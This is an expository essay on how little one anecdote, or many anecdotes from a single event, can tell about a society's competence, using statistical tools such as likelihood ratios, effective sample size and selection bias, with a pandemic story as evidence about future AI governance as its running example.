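The ceiling of 1.12 applies when the pandemic response has only two grades, and the woman could exceed it with evidence of a more extreme response. With more grades, the ceiling is the highest likelihood ratio of any grade. If a total collapse of public health had a probability of 0.05 in societies that will handle AI badly and 0.01 in those that will handle it well, knowing that one had occurred would give a ratio of 5. But her story of a blocked test would still be weak evidence, because collapses are rare and tests are also blocked in societies where nothing has collapsed. To get a ratio near 5, she would need an observation that hardly ever occurs without a collapse.

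### The data processing inequality

Engineers who study communication have a general result of this kind. Suppose a signal U affects X, and X affects Y, and U and Y have no other connection. The data processing inequality is

I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X)

where I is mutual information, the average amount that a person learns about one variable by observing the other. In plain words, nobody can expect to learn more about the original from a copy of a copy than from the first copy. A person can sharpen a photograph or summarize a report, but this adds no information about the scene or the events unless it brings in something from another source.

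Here U is the AI response, X is the pandemic response and Y is whether the woman finds a story. The AI response does not cause the earlier pandemic response, but the inequality requires only the pattern of independence, not a particular direction of cause. A yes-or-no question at even odds has one bit of uncertainty. Learning the true level of competence would remove, on average, about 0.029 bits of her uncertainty about the AI response. Learning how the pandemic response went would remove about 0.0026 bits, and looking for a story would remove about 0.0005.

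Polyanskiy and Wu survey stronger versions of the inequality, which limit how much information gets through a noisy link. If a link flips a yes-or-no signal with probability δ in either direction, at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information gets through. At even odds, the link between competence and the AI response is of this kind with δ = 0.4, so the limit is 0.2², or 4%. At most 4% of whatever the woman learns about general competence is also information about AI.

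The inequality concerns averages, but the woman has one particular story. Roche and Shogenji stress that a result about what someone can expect to learn before making an observation does not settle how strongly a given observation supports a given claim. Their theorem and the ceiling apply to the single observation, so they are more useful for judging an anecdote.

### Correlations along a chain

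Competence and how badly a response went are both matters of degree, so we can use correlations for them. Under the right conditions, correlations multiply along a chain, much as the gaps did.

Measure each quantity in standard deviations from its average. If X has a correlation of a with Y, and Z has a correlation of b with Y, we can write

X = aY + √(1 − a²) H

Z = bY + √(1 − b²) K

where H and K are the parts of X and Z that have no correlation with Y. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives the correlation between X and Z:

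ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × (correlation of H and K)

If X and Z have no connection except through Y, then H and K do not correlate, and only ab is left.

Suppose that the severity of the testing failure has a correlation of 0.6 with how badly the whole pandemic response went. Suppose also that this has a correlation of 0.5 with general incompetence, which in turn has a correlation of 0.5 with how badly the AI response will go. The correlation along the whole chain is

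0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

The square of this correlation is 0.0225, so the testing failure accounts for about 2% of the variance in AI responses. These links are stronger than those in the yes-or-no chain, whose correlations were about 0.44, 0.30 and 0.20, with a product of 0.027.

The correlation also gives the woman her best estimate. Suppose the testing failure was two standard deviations worse than average, or worse than about 98% of such episodes if severity follows a bell curve. She should estimate that the pandemic response was 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations worse than average, that competence is 0.6 below average, and that the AI response will be 0.3 worse than average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because each estimate moves back towards the average, and moves further when the link is weaker. If the other quantities follow bell curves too, there is about a 62% chance that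 the AI response will be worse than average. That is more than the 51% from the yes-or-no chain, partly because the links are stronger and partly because the failure is extreme. But the story narrows the range of AI responses she should consider possible by only about 1%.

*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the correlation between X and Z depends on H and K. H and K can have any correlation from −1 to 1, so the correlation between X and Z can be anywhere in the range ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). With two links of 0.5, the range is −0.5 to 1. Two equally strong links must each exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that X and Z correlate positively, and few correlations in social science are that high. The product ab is still a reasonable estimate for someone who knows only the two correlations. The post proves that ab is the average over all possible arrangements,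 if we treat every direction in which the variables could vary as equally likely. Social scientists would regard a correlation of 0.3 as quite strong, but two such links give an estimate of only 0.09.

Each variable in a chain can correlate positively with the next without the first correlating positively with the last. Good Morning America gives a baseball example from an article in *The American Statistician*. Among New York Yankees players with over 300 turns at bat in a season, those who hit more triples tended to have more hits, and those with more hits tended to have more home runs, but those who hit more triples did not tend to hit more home runs. A likely reason is that triples depend more on speed and home runs more on strength.

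A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests looking at the causes to judge whether correlations between X and Y and between Y and Z imply one between X and Z. They often do if Y lies on the causal path between X and Z, or if Y causes both, but not merely because X and Z both cause Y. For example, a virus's early arrival and the authorities' incompetence can both raise a country's death toll, and so correlate with it, without correlating with each other.

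### If the observation has a direct route

All these limits assume that the woman can learn about AI from the story only through what it shows about the pandemic response. That assumption would be false if the official who blocked the test were also going to make decisions about AI. The story would then be evidence about the official as well as the system, and the official would directly affect the outcome.

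Suppose the probabilities of finding the story are still 0.9 after a bad pandemic response and 0.5 after a good one if the AI response will be bad, but 0.75 and 0.35 if the AI response will be good. They are lower in the second case because a good AI response is more likely if the official does not block things. The probability of the story given a good AI response is now 0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.558. The likelihood ratio for a bad AI response rises to 0.732/0.558, or 1.31, which is well above the ceiling of 1.12 and moves even odds to a probability of 57%.

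Similarly, Schum and Martin describe how a witness's behavior can be evidence in addition to the event the witness reports. For instance, testimony against a friend deserves more weight than the same testimony from someone who doesn't favor that person.

An observation can even support a remote claim more than a nearer one if it also bears on the remote claim directly. In an example from Roche and Shogenji, someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and reveals that it is either the ace of hearts or a jack, queen or king of any suit. This raises the probability that the card is a heart from 25% to 31%. Being a heart makes the card more likely to be a king, a queen or the ace of hearts. But the revelation raises the probability of this last claim from 17% to 69%, because it bears on the claim directly as well as through the suit.

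A direct route can also work in the opposite direction. Perhaps stories of blocked tests embarrass governments into reforming their agencies before AI becomes urgent. Suppose that if the AI response will be good, the probabilities of finding the story are 0.95 and 0.55 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The likelihood ratio for a bad AI response is then 0.732/0.758, or about 0.97, so the woman should become slightly more optimistic about AI after reading about the failure.

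She should therefore ask whether the story would still matter for AI if she already knew everything about how the pandemic response went. If the official has retired and the agency has nothing to do with AI, it probably wouldn't. If the same official, law or committee will be involved with AI, she should treat that connection as a separate, shorter chain. Where data exist, correlations can also reveal an extra connection. If three variables form a chain with a correlation of 0.5 at each link, the product is 0.25. *When is correlation transitive* notes that an actual correlation of 0.4 between the two ends would be some evidence of another factor that affects all three.

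### If the links are nearly deterministic

A link with a gap close to 1 weakens the evidence very little. Suppose the agency's letter to the laboratory quotes a national law that forbids all private laboratories from testing. The letter is nearly conclusive evidence that the law exists, so one letter to one laboratory can almost settle a question about national testing policy.

Even so, the letter need not settle anything about AI. Suppose the woman could infer the pandemic response from the story, and competence from the pandemic response, with near certainty, so that both links had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The story's likelihood ratio for a bad AI response would rise from 1.03 to about 1.48, but it would stay below 1.5 because the link between competence and AI would be as weak as before.

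Small losses also add up in a long chain. With a gap of 0.95 at every link, less than half of the original gap is left after 14 links and less than 1% after 90. *The Telephone Theorem*, a post that compares the world to the game in which players whisper a message down a line, concludes that over long distances any information not perfectly conserved is completely lost. Arguments from anecdotes seldom have more than half a dozen links, so a few good links can keep them useful. A law or a shared database is more likely to be a good link than a general trait such as competence.

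### If the probabilities are guesses

The woman has guessed all six inputs, so she should check how much her answer depends on them. Here is what happens if one of them changes and the others stay the same:

| Input that changes | From | To | Likelihood ratio for a bad AI response | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.03 | 50.8% |
| Finds a story although the pandemic response was good | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.01 | 50.2% |
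| Finds a story although the pandemic response was good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.09 | 52.2% |
| Pandemic response is bad although competence is high | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 51.8% |
| Competence is high although the AI response will be bad | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 52.0% |

Although some of these changes are large, none of them alone moves even odds by as much as three percentage points. The last three together would give a likelihood ratio of 1.65 and raise her belief to 62%. She can draw a strong conclusion from one story only if every link is strong.

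She may also be unsure how strong each link is. For example, she might think it equally likely that general competence has no connection with AI (a gap of 0) or that it has a closer one than she assumed (a gap of 0.4). The average is 0.2, the figure she used, so the result for the whole chain is the same. Because the gaps multiply, she can use her average for each link, provided that her errors are independent of each other and of how the AI response turns out.

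Her errors may not be independent, because someone who overestimates how consistently institutions behave will probably do so at every link. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that all three gaps are twice her estimates or that they are all zero. The average gap for each link is unchanged, but the gap for the whole chain is now half of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.096, which is four times the original 0.024. Her answer then depends mainly on whether institutions have much in common.

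There is some evidence that she gains something by estimating each step instead of guessing the final answer, although one could object that multiplying guesses gives a false air of precision. Schum and Martin asked 20 people to judge the evidence in a court case, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by estimating separate probabilities, which Schum and Martin then combined. People agreed with one another most when they estimated the separate steps. Doing so also largely stopped them from treating contradictory statements as if they supported each other, which they sometimes did when judging the testimony as a whole. However, agreement does not prove accuracy, and Schum and Martin acknowledged that no study of this kind has an uncontroversial standard of correct performance.

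The woman can also avoid most of the guessing by asking how confident she would be about AI if she knew for certain that her institutions were incompetent. If her answer is 60%, and the story bears on AI only through what it shows about her institutions, it cannot justify 80% confidence, whatever the other four probabilities are.

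## How many independent observations there are at the level of the question

Suppose the woman keeps searching and finds 200 stories of blocked tests, missing masks and unanswered telephones, all from the same pandemic. Her question is about how her society handles crises, and these stories cover only one crisis. In her model, nothing about this pandemic can multiply her odds that her society will respond badly to AI by more than 1.12. If she mistakenly treated the stories as independent, she would multiply her odds by 0.732/0.708 for each one. Her odds would rise nearly 800-fold, and she would be 99.9% sure of a bad response.

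Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values of AI language models, cites Hurlbert's account of it, in which a researcher pools repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. The woman could avoid it by studying whole crises, but her society has been through only a few.

### Effective sample size

To find out what 200 stories are worth, give each one a score for how badly the institution in it performed. Let the scores have variance σ², and let any two scores from the same crisis have a correlation of ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the sum of m scores is made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average score:

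σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent stories that would be as informative as the m correlated ones:

n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no observations, where p(1 − p) replaces σ². Survey statisticians call the divisor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect.

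As m grows, n approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, because averaging more stories removes what is peculiar to each one but not what they have in common.

| Correlation between stories (ρ) | 10 stories count as | 200 stories count as | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If ρ is 0.5, the woman's 200 stories count as about two independent stories, and another 200 would make almost no difference. Clemen and Winkler studied the same problem for people who consult several sources with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They found that the upper limits on the information's precision and value tend to be "remarkably low".

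When several AI models judge the same item, the number of independent judgments can be much smaller than the number of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified the same software packages were equivalent to about 1.6. That implies an average correlation of about 0.52, and with that correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to two independent ones. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. For the most self-consistent model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty to 1.123.

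### What the correlation depends on

We can split the score of a story into three parts:

score = μ + e + s

Here μ is how badly her society performs in an average crisis, e is how much worse than average this crisis went, and s is how much this story differs from others about the same crisis. Two stories from the same crisis have the same e, while their values of s are unrelated. Their covariance is therefore the variance of e, and

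ρ = between-event variance / (between-event variance + within-event variance)

This is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation among stories that comes from the event they belong to.

The woman hasn't measured ρ, but she can estimate it from her earlier guesses. Suppose she investigates many agencies, and each yields a story with probability 0.9 if the pandemic response was bad and 0.5 if it was good. She starts with a 55% probability that it was bad, so the between-event variance is 0.4² × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.04. The total variance is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. Dividing the between-event variance by the total gives a ρ of about 0.2. On her assumptions, then, any number of stories from one pandemic can provide no more information than about five independent stories from different crises.

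Medical researchers often measure ρ because they recruit patients through doctors' practices, and patients of the same practice tend to be alike. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) gives ρ for 112 variables in 73 practices in and around Vermont. The median was 0.0185, but ρ was 0.005 for whether a patient smoked and 0.288 for whether a patient had had a kidney test on time. With these values, the formula gives about 75 independent observations from 120 patients of one practice for a question about smoking, and about 3.4 for a question about kidney tests.

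The difference makes sense because a practice's routines largely determine when it orders tests, but it has little control over who smokes. Littenberg and MacLean found that measures of the quality of care had a median ρ of 0.088, compared with 0.017 for patients' physical characteristics. Anecdotes about institutions usually describe what the institution did, so the ρ for what they describe is probably closer to that of the kidney tests than to that of smoking.

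Even a small ρ matters when there are many observations per group. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. With a ρ of 0.017, the 128 patients carried only as much information as 84 independent ones. The investigator had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but the actual chance was 61%, and a journal rejected the paper.

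The effective sample size also depends on the question. If the woman wants to know how badly her society handled this pandemic, then e is part of what she is trying to estimate rather than a source of error. Her 200 stories then count as 200 if they are a fair sample, which they may well not be. Even so, they can be almost no evidence about how her society handles crises in general.

### One event or ten

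Kerry and Bland (1998), in *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, give the variance of an average of m observations from one group as the between-group variance plus the within-group variance divided by m. Suppose the between-event variance is 1 and the within-event variance is 4, which gives the same ρ of 0.2 as the woman's guesses. The error variance of 100 stories from one event, as an estimate of how her society usually performs, is

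1 + 4/100 = 1.04

One story from each of ten events has an error variance of

(1 + 4)/10 = 0.5

Ten stories from ten events are therefore about twice as informative as 100 stories from one. Here are some other ways to collect stories:

| Stories | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 1 from one event | 5.00 |
| 100 from one event | 1.04 |
| Any number from one event | Always above 1.00 |
| 1 from each of five events | 1.00 |
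| 1 from each of ten events | 0.50 |
| 10 from each of ten events | 0.14 |
| 1 from each of 100 events | 0.05 |

Adding new events helps more when events differ more from one another. If the between-event variance were 0.01, the error variance would be 0.05 for the 100 stories from one event and 0.40 for the ten stories from ten events, so the 100 stories would give the better estimate.

Killip and colleagues found the same trade-off in their trial. With four doctors, the investigator would have needed almost 320 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but 160 would have been enough with 16 doctors.

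People who ask high-level questions often have to work with a handful of cases because they can't add more. A medical researcher can usually recruit another practice, but someone studying a country's pandemics is limited to those that have occurred.

### What four cases can settle

Suppose the woman decides that her society has been through four comparable crises and that it failed in all of them. Let p be the long-run rate of failure in such crises. If she treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), and the crises are independent given p, then the probability of four failures is p⁴. After seeing them, her probability density for p is 5p⁴, where the 5 makes the total probability equal to 1. The probability that the failure rate is below some value x is therefore

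P(p < x) = x⁵

For a 95% interval, she can cut off 2.5% at each end. Solving x⁵ = 0.025 gives 0.48, and x⁵ = 0.975 gives 0.995. Her society may fail in anywhere from about half of such crises to nearly all of them.

The four cases are enough for her to reject the claim that her society rarely fails, because the probability that its failure rate is below 25% is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Her probability that it will fail in the next such crisis is 5/6, or 83%. But she can't confidently distinguish a failure rate of 60% from one of 90%, because four failures are only about five times as probable at the higher rate.

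The standard textbook method would mislead her. It estimates the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), using the observed rate for p. Four failures out of four give a standard error of zero, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the theorem for tests of AI models with fewer than a few hundred data points.

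Small samples are also sensitive to how people classify each case. If a historian persuades her that one of the four responses was a success after all, the interval becomes 0.28 to 0.95. With 40 cases, one reclassification would hardly change the interval.

### Who decides which cases are comparable

A reference class is the set of cases someone uses to estimate a rate. The woman had to choose hers because there is no official list of crises comparable to the one she is worried about. She could count only pandemics, or add floods, wars and bank failures, or include other countries' pandemics. People who already expect failure can easily remember the failures and find reasons why the successes were different. To guard against this, she can write down her criterion for inclusion before she looks up how each case went, and repeat the calculation with another reasonable class. If the two classes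 give very different answers, the result depends mainly on her choice of class.

Widening the class gives her more cases but makes them less relevant. The formula for stories also works one level up, with whole events in place of stories. Suppose she knows exactly how each crisis went and that crises of one kind have a variance of 1. She has four cases of the right kind and 20 of another kind, and she expects the average for the other kind to differ from the one she wants by about half a standard deviation. Squaring this gives a variance of 0.25. The error variance is

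1/4 = 0.25 for the four close cases

0.25 + 1/20 = 0.30 for the 20 others

So the four close cases are slightly better, and they would be at least as good however many of the others she had. If she had only two close cases, their error variance would be 0.5 and the 20 others would be better. If she uses all 24 and weights each group by the inverse of its error variance, the error variance falls to 0.14. To do this, she has to estimate how different the two groups are.

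Cases can also look comparable when the risk is rising from one to the next. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, decides the warnings are worthless, then takes 1,000 mg and dies. The three safe doses were not fair tests of the fourth, because the risk rises with the dose. Alexander contrasts this with a commentator who predicts at every election that the winners will abolish democracy. There is no reason to expect that risk to rise with each election, so each peaceful term is a fair test of the prediction.

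The cases should also be independent. Three waves of one pandemic under the same health minister are closer to one case than to three. A government may learn from one crisis and handle the next one better, in which case its early failures are a poor guide to how it handles later crises.

### How far one dramatic event should move a forecast

Alexander has also argued that a person with a well-formed forecast should change it only slightly after a single event, however dramatic. His main example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely, one that lab leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades and the other that they do so in 10%. That person would put the chance of such a pandemic in the next decade at about 21%. Proof that COVID-19 was a leak would make the 33% theory about three times as likely as the other and raise the forecast to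 about 27.5%, while proof that it was not would lower the forecast to about 20%. Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably also ban it at 20%, so the origin of COVID-19 matters much less than people assume.

He makes the same point about common events. There have been more than a hundred mass shootings in the United States, so anyone who wants to know which political side commits more of them can count them, and the latest one barely changes the total. Similarly, if about 10% of people have sexually harassed someone, a community of 10,000 people contains about 1,000 harassers, so a news report that it contains at least one should not change anybody's opinion of it.

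Learning too much from one case can also push people from one mistake to the opposite one. Alexander belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's major donors, people told effective altruists to denounce deceptive executives early, even without proof, and to insist on strong boards. Then OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without publicly proving its accusations, and soon had to take him back. This time the lessons were to accuse nobody without proof and to beware of strong boards. Some readers answered that the two situations were different enough for both sets of lessons to be right, which is possible, but two cases are too few to show it.

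Alexander lists several exceptions:

- People still have to respond to the event itself, for instance by sending aid after a hurricane.
- The event may remind them to bring an old forecast up to date with everything that has happened since they made it.
- It may reveal a flaw in their model, such as a terrorist group that nobody knew about.
- They may have considered the event so unlikely that even one occurrence requires a big change.
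- Some facts are not draws from a distribution at all. Someone whose spouse is unfaithful at the first opportunity has learned a lot about that spouse.

He also thinks dramatic events are very useful for coordination, even when they teach people little. Many people in Hollywood already knew about sexual abuse before the accusations against the producer Harvey Weinstein, but the accusations gave everyone who wanted to act a moment to do it together.

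His readers' most important reply was that most people start with no model. Before 2020, hardly anyone had an opinion on how often viruses escape from laboratories, and many people had never heard that scientists deliberately make some viruses more dangerous. Nobody has time to study every possible disaster, so it can be reasonable to ignore a subject until something happens and then change one's mind a lot.

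The mathematics supports this reply, because the change depends on both how widely a person's theories differ and their combined forecast. The first row below is Alexander's example, the next three are from his readers, and the last describes someone who has already seen about 100 relevant cases.

| Belief about how many decades have a lab-leak pandemic | Forecast before | Forecast after one |
|---|---|---|
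| 33% or 10%, equally likely | 21% | 27.5% |
| Any rate p, with probability density proportional to (1 − p)³ | 20% | 33% |
| 90% with probability 0.1, otherwise 10% | 18% | 50% |
| All of them with probability 0.2, otherwise none | 20% | 100% |
| A rate based on about 20 occurrences in 100 cases | 20% | 21% |

All five people start with nearly the same forecast, but the same event shifts their forecasts by anywhere from 1 to 80 percentage points. Someone who says "about 20%" without having thought about it probably has a belief more like those in the middle rows.

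However, people who have never considered a question can still look up what happened before. Suppose the previous five decades had contained one such pandemic, and some people suspect the 1977 influenza was one. That record would be 729 times as probable with a true rate of 10% as with a rate of 90%, so the person in the third row would have given up the 90% theory before COVID-19. People who consider a wide range of theories plausible often have not yet looked at the earlier cases. They should do that first, if they have time, and then count the new event as one more case.

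Changing a belief only slightly is also wrong if none of a person's theories made the event likely. *Update more slowly!*, a forecaster's advice, gives the example of a self-described psychic who correctly predicts three coin flips. An observer might consider only luck, psychic powers and a coin with two heads, and not think that she may have practised flipping the coin or swapped it as it landed. The author recommends thinking of more explanations before changing any probabilities. One commenter agreed that people should allow for explanations outside their list, but objected to the word "slowly" because changing a belief too little is as much a mistake as changing it too much.

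Finally, an event can change how often similar events will happen. Alexander says that terrorist attacks continued at about the same rate after 11 September 2001 as before, and takes this as a sign that people overreacted. His critics pointed out that governments also greatly increased security, which may have prevented attacks. Others argued that notorious school shootings inspire imitators. In these cases, even a carefully counted past rate is a poor forecast.

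The absence of an event is usually weak evidence too. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers the fear that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon. If someone thinks this theory is as likely as there being no such risk, sending three new types without a nuclear attack only lowers the theory's probability from 50% to 48.5%. The absence of an event is much stronger evidence against a confident prediction. If a commentator gives a 90% chance of dictatorship in every presidential term, and a listener starts with even odds that the commentator is right, three terms without a dictatorship reduce those odds to about one in a thousand.

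### Choosing between few cases and many stories

A few high-level cases are better evidence than many stories when events differ a lot from one another, nearly all the stories come from one or two events, and the cases resemble the one in question. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, five events with one story each are better than any number of stories from a single event. Someone who has 200 stories about one crisis would therefore learn more from reading about a different crisis than from collecting more stories about the same one.

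If there are several events with different numbers of stories, it is better to use everything in a multilevel model, which has a separate term for each level, like the equation for the score above. Suppose the woman has 100 stories from the last pandemic and one from each of nine other crises. She could simply average all 109, but the pandemic would then dominate, and the error variance would be 0.88. She would do better to throw away 99 of the pandemic stories and average the remaining ten, with an error variance of 0.5. A multilevel model does better still. It gives each event a weight proportional to

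1 / (1 + 4/m)

where m is the number of stories from that event. The pandemic then gets about five times the weight of each other crisis, instead of 100 times, and the error variance falls to 0.36.

A multilevel model needs a reasonable number of events to estimate the between-event variance. Stories from one event contain no information about how much events differ, so the value has to come from somewhere else. The clustered standard error, a simpler method that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also needs many groups. It treats each group as a single observation if its members are identical and equals the ordinary standard error if they are unrelated. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for this method. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8–12% of the time.

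With fewer groups, a Bayesian multilevel model can be more suitable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes one for AI models that answer several questions on each of several tasks. It assumes that performance on each task varies around an overall level, and estimates both that level and the spread around it. With only four or five events, though, the answer will depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about the spread, so the analyst should try several and report how much the answer changes.

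Sometimes the right conclusion is that the data are insufficient to answer the question. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that a medical trial with a fixed number of practices may be unable to detect the effect researchers are looking for, however many patients each practice enrols. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which five groups receive a treatment and five do not. If the treatment has an effect of half a standard deviation and ρ is above 0.079, even an infinite number of patients would not give an 80% chance of detecting it.

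The woman can check whether more stories would help before she collects them. She can imagine having so many stories about each of her four crises that she knows exactly how badly each one went. With a between-event variance of 1, the standard error of their average would still be √(1/4), or 0.5, and a 95% interval would extend about one standard deviation in each direction. If she would act differently at the two ends of that interval, more stories about the same four crises won't be enough for her to decide.

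Whether four cases are enough therefore depends on the decision. If she would store food and medicine at any risk of failure above 40%, four failures out of four are enough, because the whole interval, from 48% to 99.5%, is above her threshold. If she would emigrate only at a risk above 80%, the interval contains values on both sides of her threshold, and she should say that she doesn't know whether the risk is high enough.

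## How an anecdote came to be noticed

The woman has been assuming a 50% chance of finding a story of a blocked test even if her society handled the pandemic well. If she spends an afternoon searching online, the chance is probably closer to 100%, because a single blunder is enough for a story. The competence of the health authorities depends on how often they blunder, and one story is very weak evidence of that.

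### Existence and frequency

Suppose the authorities made 10,000 decisions during the pandemic, and each had the same chance p of being a blunder, independently of the others. The probability of at least one blunder among N decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the blunder rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one blunder is 99.995%. If the rate is 1%, the chance is even closer to 100%. The likelihood ratio for the higher rate is only about 1.00005, so someone who starts out 50% confident in the higher rate should move to 50.001%.

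The total number of blunders is much better evidence. The lower rate would produce about 10 of them and the higher rate about 100. If the woman learned that there were k blunders, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate would be

(0.01/0.001)ᵏ × (0.99/0.999)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Each additional blunder multiplies the ratio in favour of the higher rate by about 10. A total of 39 slightly favours the lower rate, 40 favours the higher rate by about 7 to 1, and 100 favours the higher rate by more than 10⁶⁰ to 1.

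The existence of a blunder means more when there were few chances to make one:

| Decisions | At least one blunder if the rate is 0.1% | If the rate is 1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.996% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 100% | 1.00005 |

A question about a whole society nearly always belongs in the last row, unless answering it only requires knowing whether something has ever happened.

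How she came across the blunder also matters. If she picks one of the 10,000 decisions at random and it is a blunder, the likelihood ratio is 10, because a random pick is ten times as likely to be a blunder at the higher rate. If she instead searches until she finds a blunder, the ratio is 1.00005, even if she ends up with the same documents.

She can recover some of the lost information by counting how many decisions she reads. If she goes through them in random order and the first blunder is the nth decision, the likelihood ratio is

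10 × (0.99/0.999)ⁿ⁻¹

Finding a blunder among the first 255 decisions is evidence for the higher rate, and having to read more than 255 is evidence for the lower one. A search engine would bring up a blunder at once at either rate, so she would never learn n.

### From blunder to story

Most blunders never become stories. Somebody has to record the blunder, a journalist has to report it, readers have to share it, and the woman has to find it. The chance of each step happening depends on many things besides how common blunders are.

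Well-run states often record more of their mistakes, because they have auditors, complaints procedures and laws that let journalists request documents. Here is an invented example of two countries that each make 10,000 decisions:

| | Careful and open country | Careless and secretive country |
|---|---|---|
| Blunders | 10 | 100 |
| Blunders that somebody records | 9 | 20 |
| Blunders that journalists report | 6 | 4 |

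The careful country makes a tenth as many blunders as the other, but its newspapers print more stories about blunders. A reader who compared the two countries by their newspapers would wrongly conclude that the careful one blunders more.

Newspapers also have limited space. One with room for five stories about official blunders can fill it whether there were ten blunders or a hundred, and it will probably choose the worst or strangest. It won't report that a clerk processed a form correctly. In *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, Gwern Branwen remarks that it is a bit odd to accuse the news of selection bias, since selecting is arguably its only function.

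Readers then filter the stories again by passing on the ones that shock them. Branwen adds that people sometimes copy an incident and disguise its source, so others hear about a single event dozens of times. These copies are even less independent than different stories from the same pandemic.

Finally, people search for evidence of what they already believe. The woman will probably type "health agency blocked test" rather than "health agency approved test quickly", and the search engine will return matching results. Police can make the same mistake once they have a suspect. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of ways to reduce this bias, uses a case based on the Schiedammer Park murder, in which someone attacked two children and killed one of them. The suspect had offered a boy money for sex in the same park weeks before. He confessed to the murder, and the court wrongly convicted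 him. Detectives who look closely at one man will find more suspicious facts about him than about people they haven't looked at, and should allow for this before they compare him with other suspects.

### Stories from eight billion people

Branwen's main argument is that selection gets stronger as the population grows and the media reach more of it. It starts from a remark known as Littlewood's law, after the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, that an ordinary person experiences a "miracle" about once a month. Among eight billion people, something that happens to one person in a billion each month will happen about eight times a month. In a country of 250 million, something that happens to one person in a million each day will happen more than 90,000 times a year. Such events could fill every newspaper, so everything in the news could be true and still be a fluke.

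Suppose someone in a village of 100 people hears ten stories of bad behaviour, each about a different villager. A tenth of the village has behaved badly, which is worth knowing. In a "global village" of ten billion people, ten such stories concern one person in a billion. Branwen concludes that the listener learns essentially nothing from them about everyone else.

Extreme events can also have peculiar causes. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, Jewish institutions in the United States received a series of bomb threats. The culprits included a Jewish man in Israel, whose lawyers blamed a brain tumour, and a journalist who opposed Trump. Many people mistook the threats for evidence that the election had emboldened antisemites, and anyone who had suggested such culprits at the time would have seemed to be making desperate excuses.

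A system's failures can become stranger as the system improves. Branwen points out that planes no longer crash for boring reasons such as a propeller falling off, so the remaining accidents tend to be astonishing. In one, a suicidal pilot used an anti-hijacking measure to keep control of the plane. Astonishing crashes make better stories, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that flying has become more dangerous.

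The worst story from a large country can be worse than the worst from a small one simply because more decisions are made there. Suppose the quality of decisions follows a bell curve. On average, the worst of 1,000 decisions will be about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 10,000 will be about 3.9 below it. The typical decision in the country with 10,000 could therefore be half a standard deviation better than in the country with 1,000, and its worst decision would still, on average, be slightly worse.

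Branwen suggests that people may at some point have to ignore all anecdotes because they provide almost no evidence. This is reasonable for stories that have become famous worldwide, but it goes too far for stories that went through little selection. An example is a neighbour's account of the local clinic, which the listener would have heard whether the visit went well or badly.

### Do people allow for selection?

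Experiments suggest that people often don't discount a story according to how it reached them. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a story about a woman on welfare who abused the system. They told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, others that she was atypical, and a control group neither, according to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that the story made people's attitudes to welfare less positive whether they thought she was typical or not. Yet anyone who knows that a case is atypical has very little reason to judge the rest of the group by it.

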